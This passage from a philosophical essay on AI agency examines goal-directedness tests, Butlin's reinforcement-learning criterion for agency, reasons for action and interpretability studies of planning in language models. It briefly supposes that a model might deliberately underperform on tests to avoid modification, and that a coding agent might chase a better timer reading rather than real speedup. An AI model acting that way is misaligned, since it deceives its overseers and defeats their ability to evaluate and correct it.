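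To find out what each model was capable of, Everitt and colleagues tested it on the parts of a task separately and simulated how well it would do if it performed every part equally well in the full task. All the tasks used three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but the readings were noisy, with a typical error of 10%. There were four main tasks:

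- building the tallest two-block tower after measuring the blocks
- dividing blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible
- building such towers when a fifth of the model's actions went wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes appeared
- doing all of this without knowing the heights in advance

They ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task and number of blocks in March and April 2025.

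Every model measured the blocks fewer times when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully, but still seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks that involved measuring. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was all it had to do, but did no better than other models when it also had to plan.

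The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the measure reflects something stable about them. Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation, so the length of the conversation wasn't the main reason for the poor results. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better on the first task when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it fell far short of using its full abilities.

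These models are now well behind the best ones, so their particular scores matter less than how to interpret such scores. A low score doesn't show that a system has no goal. People cut corners too, and Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained the models to be brief and finish quickly, which would compete with careful measuring. A system can also score high without having a goal. A pocket calculator isn't trying to do anything, but it would score 1 because it does a long sum exactly as well as its performance on the separate steps would predict. The measure is most useful for comparing systems we already have reason to regard as pursuing the task.

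Doing well at a task also does not show that the task is a system's ultimate goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a system with quite different goals might behave helpfully because that is useful to it, or deliberately do badly on a test to avoid being modified. Success therefore becomes weaker evidence of a system's goals as the system becomes more capable.

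### Whether goals are in the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a measurement shows only how well a certain formal model fits a system. In one of their variations on the mouse and its cheese, the grid contains no cheese, and a mouse looking for it may move just like one wandering about. In another, a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, so random movement is as good a way of getting there as any other.

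MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives every mouse a score of zero when there is no cheese in the grid. Rajcic and Søgaard object that zero is then also the highest possible score, so technically all behaviour is equally goal-directed towards the cheese. This is a problem only if the score is meant to be the amount of something inside the mouse. MacDermott and colleagues treat it as a measure of evidence, and a mouse's behaviour in a grid without cheese is no evidence about whether it likes cheese, though we can test that by adding some.

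Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any piece of cheese, or just to stop being hungry. We can test each possibility, for example by swapping the cheese for bread, but there will always be finer distinctions we haven't tested. This is also true of people. Someone who goes out to buy milk may never have considered whether oat milk would do, but it is still a fact that they went out to buy milk and not a newspaper.

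Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that compete for the same cheese. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, which in turn depends on what the other expects it to do, so the calculation soon becomes unmanageable. This is a serious practical problem for measuring the goals of AI systems that interact, but a quantity that is too hard to calculate can still have a definite value.

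Dennett had a more general reply to the charge that goals exist only in the observer. In *True Believers* he imagined Martians who could predict everything people do from physics alone. They correctly predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. But he could have placed the same order with any number of other movements, with the same effect on the market. Martians who didn't realise this would have missed a real pattern, which exists whether or not an observer chooses to look for it.

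I think this reply works as long as we say exactly what we measured. Orseau and colleagues call their probabilities subjective because they depend on the goals and rules that the observer considers, and Abel and colleagues make a similar point about frames of reference. But two observers who agree on the rival hypotheses can agree on an experiment for which those hypotheses predict different behaviour, and then settle the question by observing the system. We shouldn't report a score of 0.95 without saying which goal it was for and what the alternatives were.

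### How widely to use the language of goals

Biologists are having a similar argument about cells and tissues. In *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, Bourrat and Barron (2026) want to limit the language of goals. They separate the question of whether something is a candidate for having goals from whether it is useful to explain it in terms of goals.

One test of whether something is a candidate is to imagine isolating it and putting it back at a random place in its normal environment. If it can keep itself going and reproduce, it is a candidate. Bacteria and most animals pass, and so do honey bee colonies, whose hives beekeepers routinely move. A heart does not pass, because it works only when connected to the right vessels. Neither does a gene, which can't copy itself without the rest of the cell.

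We can still say that the heart is for pumping blood, because a full mechanical account would fill a book. But Bourrat and Barron warn that such shorthand can mislead. Biologists once thought that the role of worker bees was to serve the queen, which obscured how the workers collectively control her. Bourrat and Barron call the habit of seeing goals everywhere "teleophilia".

Levin and Resnik (2026), in *Mind Everywhere*, want to use the language of goals much more widely, provided that experiments support it. They hold that a system has a goal if methods designed for goal-seeking systems let us predict and control it well. At a minimum, the system must keep working towards an outcome despite difficulties and be able to reach it from different starting points. On this basis, they count a thermostat as an agent but not a piece of granite. They accept that detecting agency depends on the observer's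 skill and that any particular claim about agency can turn out to be wrong.

One of their examples is a flatworm whose head degenerates when researchers expose it to barium. The worm then grows a new head that tolerates barium, after changing the activity of only a handful of genes, although the problem was new to it. They also argue that we can recognise a goal-seeking system by how little instruction it needs. For example, a 24-hour treatment led a frog to regrow a leg over 18 months, with the frog's cells controlling the details of the growth.

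Finding a way round an obstacle, as the flatworm did, is better evidence of pursuing a goal than producing a large effect from a small instruction, since even a washing machine does a lot of work at the press of a button. An engineer who tells a coding agent only to make training faster is likewise relying on it to deal with whatever goes wrong, and we can test whether it does.

Bourrat and Barron restrict their account to living things, and extending their first test to software would be a poor way to find out whether a system pursues a goal. A coding agent would fail the test because it can't keep itself going without computers that other people maintain. But a system can seek an outcome without maintaining itself, as a homing missile does when it follows a swerving target and destroys itself on reaching it. Self-maintenance may matter more for whether anything is at stake for the system.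 Levin and Resnik are right to rely on experiments to find out whether a system pursues a goal, although their minimum is easy to meet, as their verdict on the thermostat shows.

### Common errors

The most common mistake is to infer a goal from success alone, like concluding that a rock stuck in a pipe is trying to block it. A subtler version is to infer a goal because a system does much better than chance, without checking whether a fixed rule would have done equally well.

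People also tend to infer a system's goal from the name of its evaluator. Developers may call a system a search for fast software, but its goal may be to find programs that do well on six particular test files. The two goals lead to the same choices until someone tests the programs on a different file.

It is just as easy to dismiss a goal too quickly. If a system doesn't adapt to a change it couldn't detect, that is no evidence that it lacks a goal, since a person would have failed too. Following code doesn't rule out having a goal either. A person's behaviour also has a complete physical description, and the stockbroker's order was no less real because the Martians knew that description.

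A system that pursues a goal may still lack other things that matter for agency. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, argue that autonomy and goal-directedness don't fully capture the concept. They would also require that a system's actions follow rationally from something like beliefs and desires, and that observers can explain the actions in those terms.

### Results for the five cases

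Natural selection passes the simple form of the causal test, because populations change when the effects of their traits change. But it does not consistently move populations towards any one state, so it produces adaptation without a clear goal.

**A river network** fails this test. Water flows downhill even when that leads nowhere useful. The Jordan, for example, runs into the Dead Sea, which has no outlet.

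**The self-compiling compiler** also fails the test. If a fault in a new processor made some of the compiler's usual instructions give wrong answers, the compiler would keep producing those instructions until a programmer changed it.

The evolutionary program search passes the test within narrow limits. On a new chip, different programs would be fast, and the search would start to build on those. Changing the chip is a fairer test than rewriting the evaluator, which is part of the system and contains its goal. But if the evaluator broke, the search wouldn't look for another way to measure speed.

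**The coding agent** passes most clearly of the five if it responds to failed attempts by finding other ways to speed up training. In that case, it has the goal of faster training at least for the length of the task. But it might instead be pursuing a better reading on the timer. We could check by giving it a chance to improve the reading without speeding up training.

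## Testing for learning from consequences

A homing missile follows a swerving target without having learned anything, because engineers worked out beforehand how it should respond to each change of course. A bird that has learned by trial which pellets are good to eat worked out for itself how to respond to them. Some philosophers think a system acts, and so has agency, only if it behaves as it does because it has learned to. The strictest version of this view requires the system to have learned what its behaviour leads to.

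### Dretske's three conditions

The American philosopher Fred Dretske understood action as behaviour that thought governs. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, breaks his account into three conditions that a piece of behaviour must meet to be an action:

1. The system has internal states of some type that go together with a feature of its environment.
2. The system learns to produce the behaviour when it is in those states.
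3. It learns this partly because the states go together with that feature.

Suppose a bird pecks at various things. When it sees a red pellet, its visual system enters a certain state. The pellets taste good, so the bird learns to peck whenever it is in that state. The third condition holds because the bird would not have formed the habit if the state had occurred when it saw gravel instead. Dretske concluded that the state now represents red pellets, and that a bird in this state thinks there is a red pellet in front of it. The thought causes the pecking because of what it is about.

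Dennett asked why learning has to make this connection, when evolution or a designer could also make it. One answer is that too many things would then count as agents, including plants and thermostats. The scarlet gilia, a plant Dretske discussed, has flowers that change colour at the height of summer, so something inside it must track the season. A thermostat has an internal state that correlates with low temperatures and turns on the heating. Butlin finds this answer unsatisfying and suggests adding that an agent must have some independence from the information that went into its original form. He admits that a full defence would need more, but grants Dretske's claim that learning must make the connection.

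The idea of independence gives a reason to care about learning. The gilia changes colour because of what happened to its ancestors, and it would keep doing so for some time after the change stopped being useful. The bird pecks because of what happened to it, and would soon stop if the pellets turned bitter. But this is mainly a reason to value the ability to keep learning, rather than past learning.

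### An image classifier that meets the conditions

Butlin's main objection to Dretske concerns AlexNet, a neural network from 2012 that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. For each training picture, AlexNet assigned a probability to every category, and gradient descent then used the correct label to adjust the network's weights so that the right answer became more likely. After enough pictures, a pattern of activity in the network correlated with pandas and caused the output "panda", and training had connected the pattern to that output because of the correlation. AlexNet therefore meets all three of Dretske's conditions, so on his account it would perform an action each time it labelled a panda. Butlin thinks this result is wrong, because AlexNet has the function of classifying pictures but pursues no goal.

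Dretske did not want to count thermostats as agents, and AlexNet seems no more like an agent than they do. Anyone willing to call a thermostat an agent will not mind calling AlexNet one too.

AlexNet was trained by supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples labeled with the right answers. The feedback is based on what the system should have produced, and the system's outputs don't affect which examples it gets next. If AlexNet mistakes a panda for a brown bear, the next picture is the same as it would have been otherwise.

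In reinforcement learning, a system learns without being given the right answers. It observes its situation, acts, and receives a number called a reward. Its next situation depends partly on what it did. It has to learn to collect as much reward as possible over a whole episode, such as a game. This is hard because some actions earn nothing immediately but are the only way to reach a large reward later. Such actions have instrumental value, meaning they are worth doing for what they make possible.

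### How credit passes back to an early step

One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each action, the method works out how wrong the estimate was, using a quantity called the temporal-difference error:

error = R + γQ(s', a') − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward just received, s' is the new situation, and a' is the action that currently looks best there. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count a little less. The method then moves Q(s, a) part of the way towards the corrected value.

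Suppose a program has to speed up some training code and gets one point of reward for every minute it saves. It can make a small tweak, which saves two minutes and ends the episode. Or it can time each part of the code, which saves nothing but shows which part is slow, and then rewrite that part to save ten minutes. The discount factor γ is 0.9, every estimate starts at 0, and each update corrects half of the error.

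On its first run, the program happens to choose timing. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so it learns nothing yet. Then it rewrites the slow part:

- error for rewriting: 10 + 0 − 0 = 10
- new estimate for rewriting: 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5

Suppose it tries timing again on its second run. Timing still earns nothing, but it now leads to a situation in which the best action has an estimate of 5:

- error for timing: 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5
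- new estimate for timing: 0 + 0.5 × 4.5 = 2.25

The estimate for the tweak can never rise above 2, so the program now favors timing the code first. After many more runs, the estimates approach 10 for rewriting and 9 for timing. If γ were 0, the estimate for timing would stay at 0, and the program would end up choosing the tweak.

### Butlin's criterion

Butlin proposes that this sensitivity to later effects is what AlexNet lacks. On his criterion, something is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions:

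- It has learned, at least in part, which outputs to produce for which inputs.
- The process that led to this is sensitive to instrumental value. Information about how outputs change later inputs influences the process, and the process has the function of promoting a particular kind of feedback over episodes of interaction.

A system can meet the second condition without using the temporal-difference formula. Some systems learn a model of their environment and use it to look several steps ahead. Butlin argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023) that this may even amount to acting for reasons. Others use a cruder method, Monte Carlo control. They finish many episodes, record how much reward followed each action in each situation, and then favour the actions with the best averages. They never represent which situation an action leads to, but that situation still affects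 the averages. Butlin counts both kinds of system as agents.

He excludes two kinds of system that computer scientists study alongside these. The first is a planner that receives a complete model of its environment from a programmer. It can find an excellent route through that environment, but it hasn't learned anything. The second is a system that solves a bandit problem, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". This system learns which of several machines pays best, but pulling one lever doesn't change what the others will pay, so there are no later effects to exploit.

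Engineers call the learner in a bandit problem an agent too. But Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan point out in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that their field has standard mathematical models of an environment and none of an agent.

### Whether program search is a bandit problem

An evolutionary program search resembles a bandit problem because a program's score does not depend on which programs came before it. But a bandit problem has no equivalent of the database, which lets the search's outputs affect its later inputs. *Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2018) describes the same arrangement in searches that evolve neural networks, where offspring join the population that supplies the next parents.

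The search's choices therefore have later effects, which it may or may not learn to exploit. Suppose program A scores 10 but none of its descendants will ever beat 11, while program B scores 8 and has descendants that reach 20. A search that selects by score alone will favor A. Even after one of B's descendants reaches 20, B's own score in the database is still 8. The search builds on the successful descendant, but it learns nothing about which kinds of program tend to have high-scoring descendants.

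AlphaEvolve's separate populations do protect some weaker programs that may help later, but people wrote that rule, and the search doesn't revise it based on results. The search resembles the planner in this respect. By inference from Butlin's criterion, a standard evolutionary search is not an agent, although it is not strictly a bandit problem either. A search that raised B's value whenever B's descendants did well, and used those values to choose parents, would have a much better claim to agency.

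### A network that learned to design networks

In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) of Google Brain trained a small network, the controller, to design the architecture of other networks. For each layer, the controller chose the size, spacing and number of the filters that scan the image, and each choice became part of the input for the next. The system then built and trained the proposed network and tested it on images it had not seen. The network's accuracy was the controller's reward. If a proposal did better than the recent average, the controller became more likely to make all the choices behind it again.

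Eight hundred networks trained at once on 800 graphics processors, an unusually large scale for the time. After the controller had proposed 12,800 designs, the best had an error rate of 4.47% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Zoph and Le reduced this to 3.65% by adding more filters to each layer. The best comparable human design had an error rate of 3.74%, though a version of it that used a technique absent from the controller's design reached 3.46%.

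Whether the controller is an agent on Butlin's criterion depends on what we count as one output. If each choice is an output, the controller looks like an agent, because its early choices change its later inputs and a reward at the end gives credit to all of them. If the whole architecture is one output, the controller faces a bandit problem, since one proposal has no effect on how well the next will do. Elsken and colleagues prefer the second reading because the controller observes nothing of the outside world while choosing, and its next input is only a record of what it has just chosen.

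Butlin makes a similar judgement about translation programs that compare several possible sentences before choosing one, treating the whole sentence as the output. By the same reasoning, the controller, which he does not discuss, is probably not an agent. Elsken and colleagues also describe a later system whose state is a partly trained network and whose actions are changes to that network. Each action determines the state the system acts on next, so the case for agency is stronger.

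You would not be able to tell any of this from the finished designs. Elsken and colleagues report a comparison in which reinforcement learning and evolution both found networks with an error rate of about 3.5%, against about 4% for random search.

### Language models before and after reinforcement learning

A language model begins its training by predicting the next word in a huge collection of text. This is close to supervised learning, because the feedback is the word that came next, and the model's guess doesn't change the text that follows. Butlin therefore denies that models with only this training, such as the original GPT-3, are agents. When people use such a model to write an essay, each word it produces becomes part of its next input, but the model never learned to take advantage of that.

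Developers then began to add reinforcement learning, at first on single responses. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) represents this as a one-step episode in which the model receives a prompt, gives one response, and gets one reward. Again, this is a bandit problem if the whole response counts as one output, but not if each word does. In newer training, the model takes many steps, each of which can change a real environment or reveal something about it.

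Doing AI development doesn't guarantee the newer kind. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) trained a small model to write machine-learning code. Across 12 tasks, it scored an average of 22% higher than a much larger model that was not learning. In the main version, the small model wrote a complete solution in one go and received a score. This setup is like a bandit problem, so the model would probably fail Butlin's test, even though it designed AI systems and learned from the results.

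Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, used the many-step kind. Their model worked on faults in real software by searching files, editing code and running commands. It attempted each problem ten times, and an attempt earned 1 if the final code passed the tests and 0 if it didn't, with a deduction for taking too many steps. Training then compared each attempt with the others on the same problem. Leaving the deduction aside, if two attempts out of ten succeed, the average reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4:

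- credit for each successful attempt: (1 − 0.2) / 0.4 = +2
- credit for each failed attempt: (0 − 0.2) / 0.4 = −0.5

Every step in an attempt gets the same credit. Opening the right file gets no reward by itself, but it becomes more likely because it tends to occur in attempts that succeed. This is closer to Monte Carlo control than to Q-learning. It is also inefficient, because a pointless command in a successful attempt gets as much credit as the crucial edit.

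Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MILE*, try to separate the two by also rewarding intermediate progress, such as fixing a failing test. They pass some of this reward back to earlier steps, with a discount factor of 0.9 as in the example above. If an edit receives a reward of 0.2, the step before it gets an extra 0.036 and the one before that 0.0324. However, they also reward the model directly for finding files relevant to the solution. The more a developer rewards useful intermediate steps, the less the model has to learn through training that they are useful.

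Notes that a model writes for itself are an especially clear example of instrumental value. When a task involves more text than it can read at once, Composer 2, a model from the software company Cursor, summarises its work and continues from the summary. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the final reward in training applies to the summaries as well as the code. If a summary leaves out vital information and the work later goes wrong, training makes such summaries less likely. The user never asked for a summary, so its only value is in helping the model finish the task.

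Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, call reinforcement learning "a standard stage" in training coding agents. They compared one model before and after extra reinforcement learning on 1,700 tasks. The reward was the share of hidden checks that the finished work passed, and it fell to zero if the model broke something that already worked. Success on one test of adding features to existing software rose from 31.0% to 43.4%. On tasks that it could newly solve, the trained model wrote tests based on what the user had asked for, whereas the earlier model had tested only the cases its own code already handled. Writing such tests could earn reward only by improving the finished work. The earlier model had probably already had some reinforcement learning, since its developer used it for other models in the same series, so the comparison shows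 the effect of adding more.

Butlin's criterion doesn't require a system to gain new abilities. Dretske's bird could peck before it learned to peck at red pellets, and the criterion concerns why it now pecks selectively. It therefore doesn't matter here whether reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to do things it could already do, as some researchers think. Cursor found otherwise, since training also increased the share of problems that its model solved in at least one of several attempts.

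Butlin wrote that a language model can produce one output for the sake of later ones only if its outputs affected its inputs in training and it has a way to evaluate whole sequences. In many-step training, a model's outputs do affect its later inputs, and scoring complete attempts provides at least a version of whole-sequence evaluation. So it is reasonable to infer that coding agents trained this way meet his criterion, although he didn't assess them.

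### Copies, replicas and frozen weights

We can train a second network to copy a reinforcement learner by showing it thousands of situations and what the learner did in each. If the copying works perfectly, the two behave identically, but the copy was trained only by supervised learning. Butlin says the copy is not an agent. Its outputs have instrumental value, but only the original's training was sensitive to that value, and the copy would have learned pointless moves equally well.

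Real training can blur this distinction. Before reinforcement learning, Golubev and colleagues let their model attempt each problem ten times, then trained it to imitate the 6,548 attempts that succeeded. This raised its success rate on a standard set of problems from 11% to 20%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 39%. The imitation stage was supervised learning in form. But because the model was imitating its own successful attempts, the whole cycle favoured early steps for their later results, much as a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure would. Someone applying Butlin's criterion should therefore look at how the examples were chosen rather than rely on the method's name.

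The "swampman" is a harder case. Philosophers imagine that lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce an exact physical duplicate of a living adult, which walks, talks and makes plans but has no past. Butlin accepts that it would not be an agent at first. This is hard to believe, because the duplicate would learn from its mistakes as well as the original and be equally hard to stop.

One could avoid this result by requiring only the capacity to learn from consequences. But then a trained system would stop being an agent when its developers froze its weights, which they usually do before releasing a language model. The two versions of the criterion disagree about several cases:

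| System | Must have learned in the right way | Must be able to learn in the right way |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner before any training | No | Yes |
| Reinforcement learner after some training | Yes | Yes |
| The same learner with frozen weights | Yes | No |
| Frozen copy trained by imitation | No | No |
| Chance-made replica of an adult | Not at first | Yes |

Butlin prefers to look at a system's past because he thinks that a system is an agent if it performs actions, and that an output is an action if it has the right kind of cause. A frozen system's outputs still have that cause. He also thinks that the past gives a system a goal to succeed or fail at, just as the past gives a heart its function. A third option would be to look for reasoning at the moment of action. He replies that AlexNet and a typical game-playing program trained by reinforcement learning both do little reasoning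 before they respond, yet they produce their outputs for very different reasons.

Looking at a coding agent's past raises Dennett's question again. A running copy that started this morning has never itself been trained. It received its weights ready-made, somewhat as a newborn animal receives its instincts. If the training counts in the copy's favour, it is unclear why evolution shouldn't count in the animal's. Butlin's best reply would probably be that the copy runs the same network that learned, whereas the newborn is a new individual that grew from inherited genes. People who regard each running copy as a new individual will find this unconvincing.

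The answer may not depend on which version we choose. If a coding agent finds during a task that timing the code leads to bigger savings, it can keep timing it for the rest of the task, even though its weights stay fixed. If changes to its working text and notes count as learning, and not only changes to its weights, then a coding agent that behaves this way also has the capacity to learn from consequences.

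### Results for the five cases

Natural selection fails the test, though this is an inference, since Butlin compares selection with learning in detail but never applies his full criterion to it. He does say that his view would gain support if populations turned out not to be agents. Selection does favour nut-hoarding in squirrels because of what the nuts make possible in winter. But a variant that is harmful now gets no credit for a useful one that it would make possible many generations later, so the population doesn't learn to produce variants for their later effects.

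A river network fails the test because nothing in it learns. Butlin says much the same of glaciers, which interact with their surroundings but have no better or worse way of doing so.

The self-compiling compiler also fails the test, although Butlin doesn't discuss one. It translates a program the same way on its thousandth run as on its first, no matter how slowly the programs it has compiled run.

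Standard evolutionary program search probably fails this test because it learns which programs score well but not which ones lead to better programs later. The language model inside it may have been trained with reinforcement learning, but that describes only one part of the system, not how the search chooses which programs to build on.

The coding agent probably passes this test if its model learned from the results of multi-step tasks, as the models in current coding agents generally do. A model that had only learned to predict text would fail, even if it rewrote the training code just as well.

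## Testing for action on reasons

An engineer who thickens a beam can usually explain why she did it, but a bird that has learned to peck at red pellets can't explain why it pecks, and many philosophers would say it has no reason of its own. Philosophers who follow Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson use this difference to distinguish acting from merely behaving. On their view, a system could pursue a goal, and even learn how to pursue it, without ever acting intentionally.

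### The standard account

Singh notes in *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons* that Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957) is widely considered a founding text of the modern philosophy of action. Her test for an intentional action is a certain kind of "Why?" question. Wong explains in *Interrogating artificial agency* that an action is intentional if the person doing it is in a position to say, from their own point of view, why they are doing it. They need not have thought about the answer beforehand. Our engineer may thicken the beam out of long practice, but if someone asks, she can say that the floor has to carry a printing press.

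According to Davidson, such a reason consists of a desire and a belief. The engineer wants the floor to hold the press, and she believes that a thicker beam will hold it. Together, the desire and the belief make thickening the beam sensible, but Davidson argued in 1963 that they must also cause her to do it. She may also know that a thicker beam will earn her firm a larger fee, and she may want the money, but that isn't why she thickened the beam unless it moved her to do so. *Interpreting Anscombe's Intention §32ff* points out that Anscombe rejected the causal theory of action, which now dominates the field.

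The same event can be described in many ways, so people also do things they didn't mean to do, such as alerting a burglar by switching on a light. Kalis and Ometto, citing both Anscombe and Davidson, use "action" for behaviour that is intentional under some description and that reasons can explain. If a coding agent speeds up some training code and breaks a colleague's program in the process, the breakage is its action only if what it did was intentional under some description.

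### When a design comes out right by a slip

Davidson saw a problem with his own account. He imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope, wants to be rid of the weight, and believes he could do this by loosening his grip. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands shake and he lets go. His belief and desire gave him a reason to let go and caused him to do so, but he didn't drop the man intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant cause.

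The same thing can happen in design. Suppose the engineer wants the floor to hold, believes that a thicker beam will do it, and is about to work out the thickness. The thought of the floor collapsing makes her so nervous that she hits the wrong key and types 300 mm instead of 200 mm. By luck, 300 mm is what the press requires. Her belief and desire caused the beam to be right, but she didn't choose that thickness for a reason.

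Philosophers still disagree about what the right kind of cause is. A common suggestion is that the belief and desire must guide the behaviour, so that a different belief or desire would have led to suitably different behaviour. In a simple rectangular beam, the greatest bending stress is proportional to the load divided by the square of the thickness. If the press weighed twice as much, an engineer designing for the load would make the beam about 41% thicker. The slip would have produced 300 mm whatever the press weighed.

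An accident can still become part of a design for a reason. If the engineer notices the typing error, checks the stress and leaves the number as it is because the beam will hold, she has now chosen that thickness. So to design a feature for a reason, a system must do three things:

- represent the purpose
- choose or keep the feature because it serves that purpose
- be able to notice when the feature fails to serve it, and correct the failure

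### Reasons that nobody had

Lighter bones make it easier to fly, which is a good reason for a bird to have hollow ones. But like the other reasons Dennett found in nature, this was never anyone's reason for making them hollow.

Philosophers commonly distinguish normative reasons, which count in favour of an action, from motivating reasons, which the agent sees as counting in favour of the action and acts on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* illustrates this with a Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity may be a normative reason for introducing it, and may also be the Chancellor's motivating reason. But a corrupt Chancellor could introduce the same tax from some other motive, and the benefit to children would still count in its favour.

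Natural selection has no motivating reasons, because a population doesn't represent flight or anything else as a purpose. In *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, Butterfill draws a similar distinction between purposive actions that happen because they are in fact reasonable and those that are done for reasons. He thinks that impersonal facts, including facts about the past, can explain the first kind, while explaining the second requires mental states such as beliefs and desires. An animal's unreflective habits may be of the first kind, and so might much of what an AI system does.

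### How much acting for a reason takes

Butlin sets a fairly low standard, since he thinks that a system can act for reasons just by using a model of its environment to search ahead. Such a system works out the value of each action from what it is likely to lead to:

value of action = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome × its value)

Suppose a program can rewrite a slow part of some training code, with a 70% chance of saving ten minutes and a 30% chance of introducing a fault that costs five. The expected saving is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5 minutes. A small tweak would certainly save two minutes, so the program chooses the rewrite. If it then reads that this kind of rewrite works only 30% of the time, the expected saving falls to 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.5 minutes, and it switches to the tweak at once. A program that had merely learned from experience to favour rewriting would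 switch only after several failures. Butlin writes, in a passage that Dung quotes, that systems that search ahead act on "facts which count in favour of their actions, given their goals".

Dung replies that this is only an advanced way of pursuing a goal, which his account already counts as goal-directedness. Parts of our own brains may do similar calculations. When you reach for a cup, your motor system may compare possible movements and their results, but you can't reflect on those calculations and they aren't your reasons for anything. Dung therefore wants reasons that belong to the system as a whole, and he proposes two conditions that are together sufficient.

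The first condition is that the system has beliefs. Dung adopts Albert Newen and Tobias Starzak's account, in which beliefs are states that carry information, have some internal structure, change with new evidence, and can combine with one another and with different motives. A system that believes a chip has little memory, for example, should be able to use that belief to choose a program, price the chip or warn a customer. The second condition is that the system can reflect on its reasons as reasons, and endorse or reject them. Dung leaves open whether a system could make its reasons its own in some less sophisticated way.

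If acting for reasons required reflection, small children and most animals would probably never do it. Wong notes that philosophers long took healthy adult humans as their model and thought action required language, a view that has recently drawn heavy criticism. But Butlin's standard may be too low for judging blame, because it is hard to blame something that can't consider whether its reasons were good.

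Other philosophers would find even Dung's conditions too weak. He assumes that a system can act intentionally without being conscious, which he admits is controversial. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) objects that AI agents "are not known to have mental states" of the traditional kind, and so seem to lack genuine agency. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that a language model only maps inputs to probable outputs, and that any apparent intentionality is derived. Printed words, for example, have derived intentionality, since they are about something only because people use them that way. Keshet is mainly concerned with moral responsibility, which he thinks also requires that an agent can make commitments and attribute its actions to itself.

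*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) takes the opposite view. It defines a belief as a representation of what things are like, and a desire as a representation of a target state or a ranking of such states. Many AI systems have both by these definitions. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, reaches a similar conclusion from functionalism, the theory that something is a belief or a thought because of the causal role it plays. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) is more cautious and would call a system an agent to the extent that it adapts its actions *as if* it had beliefs and goals.

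Experiments can show whether a model contains representations that play the role of a purpose or a plan, though they can't settle whether action requires consciousness. The results matter to anyone who hasn't already ruled out agency in machines.

### Changing a plan inside a model

Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, observes that if a person gave the answers a language model gives, we would assume they wanted to help and believed what they said. To test whether anything similar is true of the model, researchers look for a pattern of internal activity that seems to represent a plan, alter it, and see what the model does.

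In an early example, described in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "like a starving rabbit". It could have improvised until it needed a rhyme, or chosen "rabbit" first and written towards it. When researchers at Anthropic suppressed the activity associated with "rabbit", the model ended the line with "a powerful habit" instead. They also planted either "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the planted word 70% of the time.

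*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a stricter test. A representation of a later word counts as a plan only if it causes the model both to produce that word and to choose earlier words that fit it. Hanna and Ameisen gave five Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the planned word "accountant" requires "an" rather than the more common "a". The two smallest models always chose "a", and only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, reliably got "an" right. Removing the activity that represented words like "accountant" made the correct "an" less likely. In cases where a model had failed, multiplying this activity by five made "an" much more likely, while boosting randomly chosen activity didn't help.

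The same models planned much less in verse. Hanna and Ameisen altered the activity that represented the rhyme at the end of a couplet's first line. The largest models then produced the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, but they did little to prepare for it in the words leading up to it. They were just as likely to reach the new rhyme from the line they had originally written. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary text prediction gives a model little reason to plan, since the training text supplies the right next word even when the model got it wrong. Reinforcement learning may encourage more planning, because a model then has to continue from its own earlier choices. If so, current coding agents, whose models are also much larger, may plan much more than these did.

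In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported a larger set of experiments in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each word in a Claude model's vocabulary, they identified a pattern of activity that tends to make the model say that word, either immediately or later. They could then swap one concept for another without changing the rest of the activity. In one couplet, the model was going to write "the coming fight". When they replaced "fight" with "light" before the model wrote the phrase, it wrote "morning light" instead, so changing the planned rhyme also changed the word before it.

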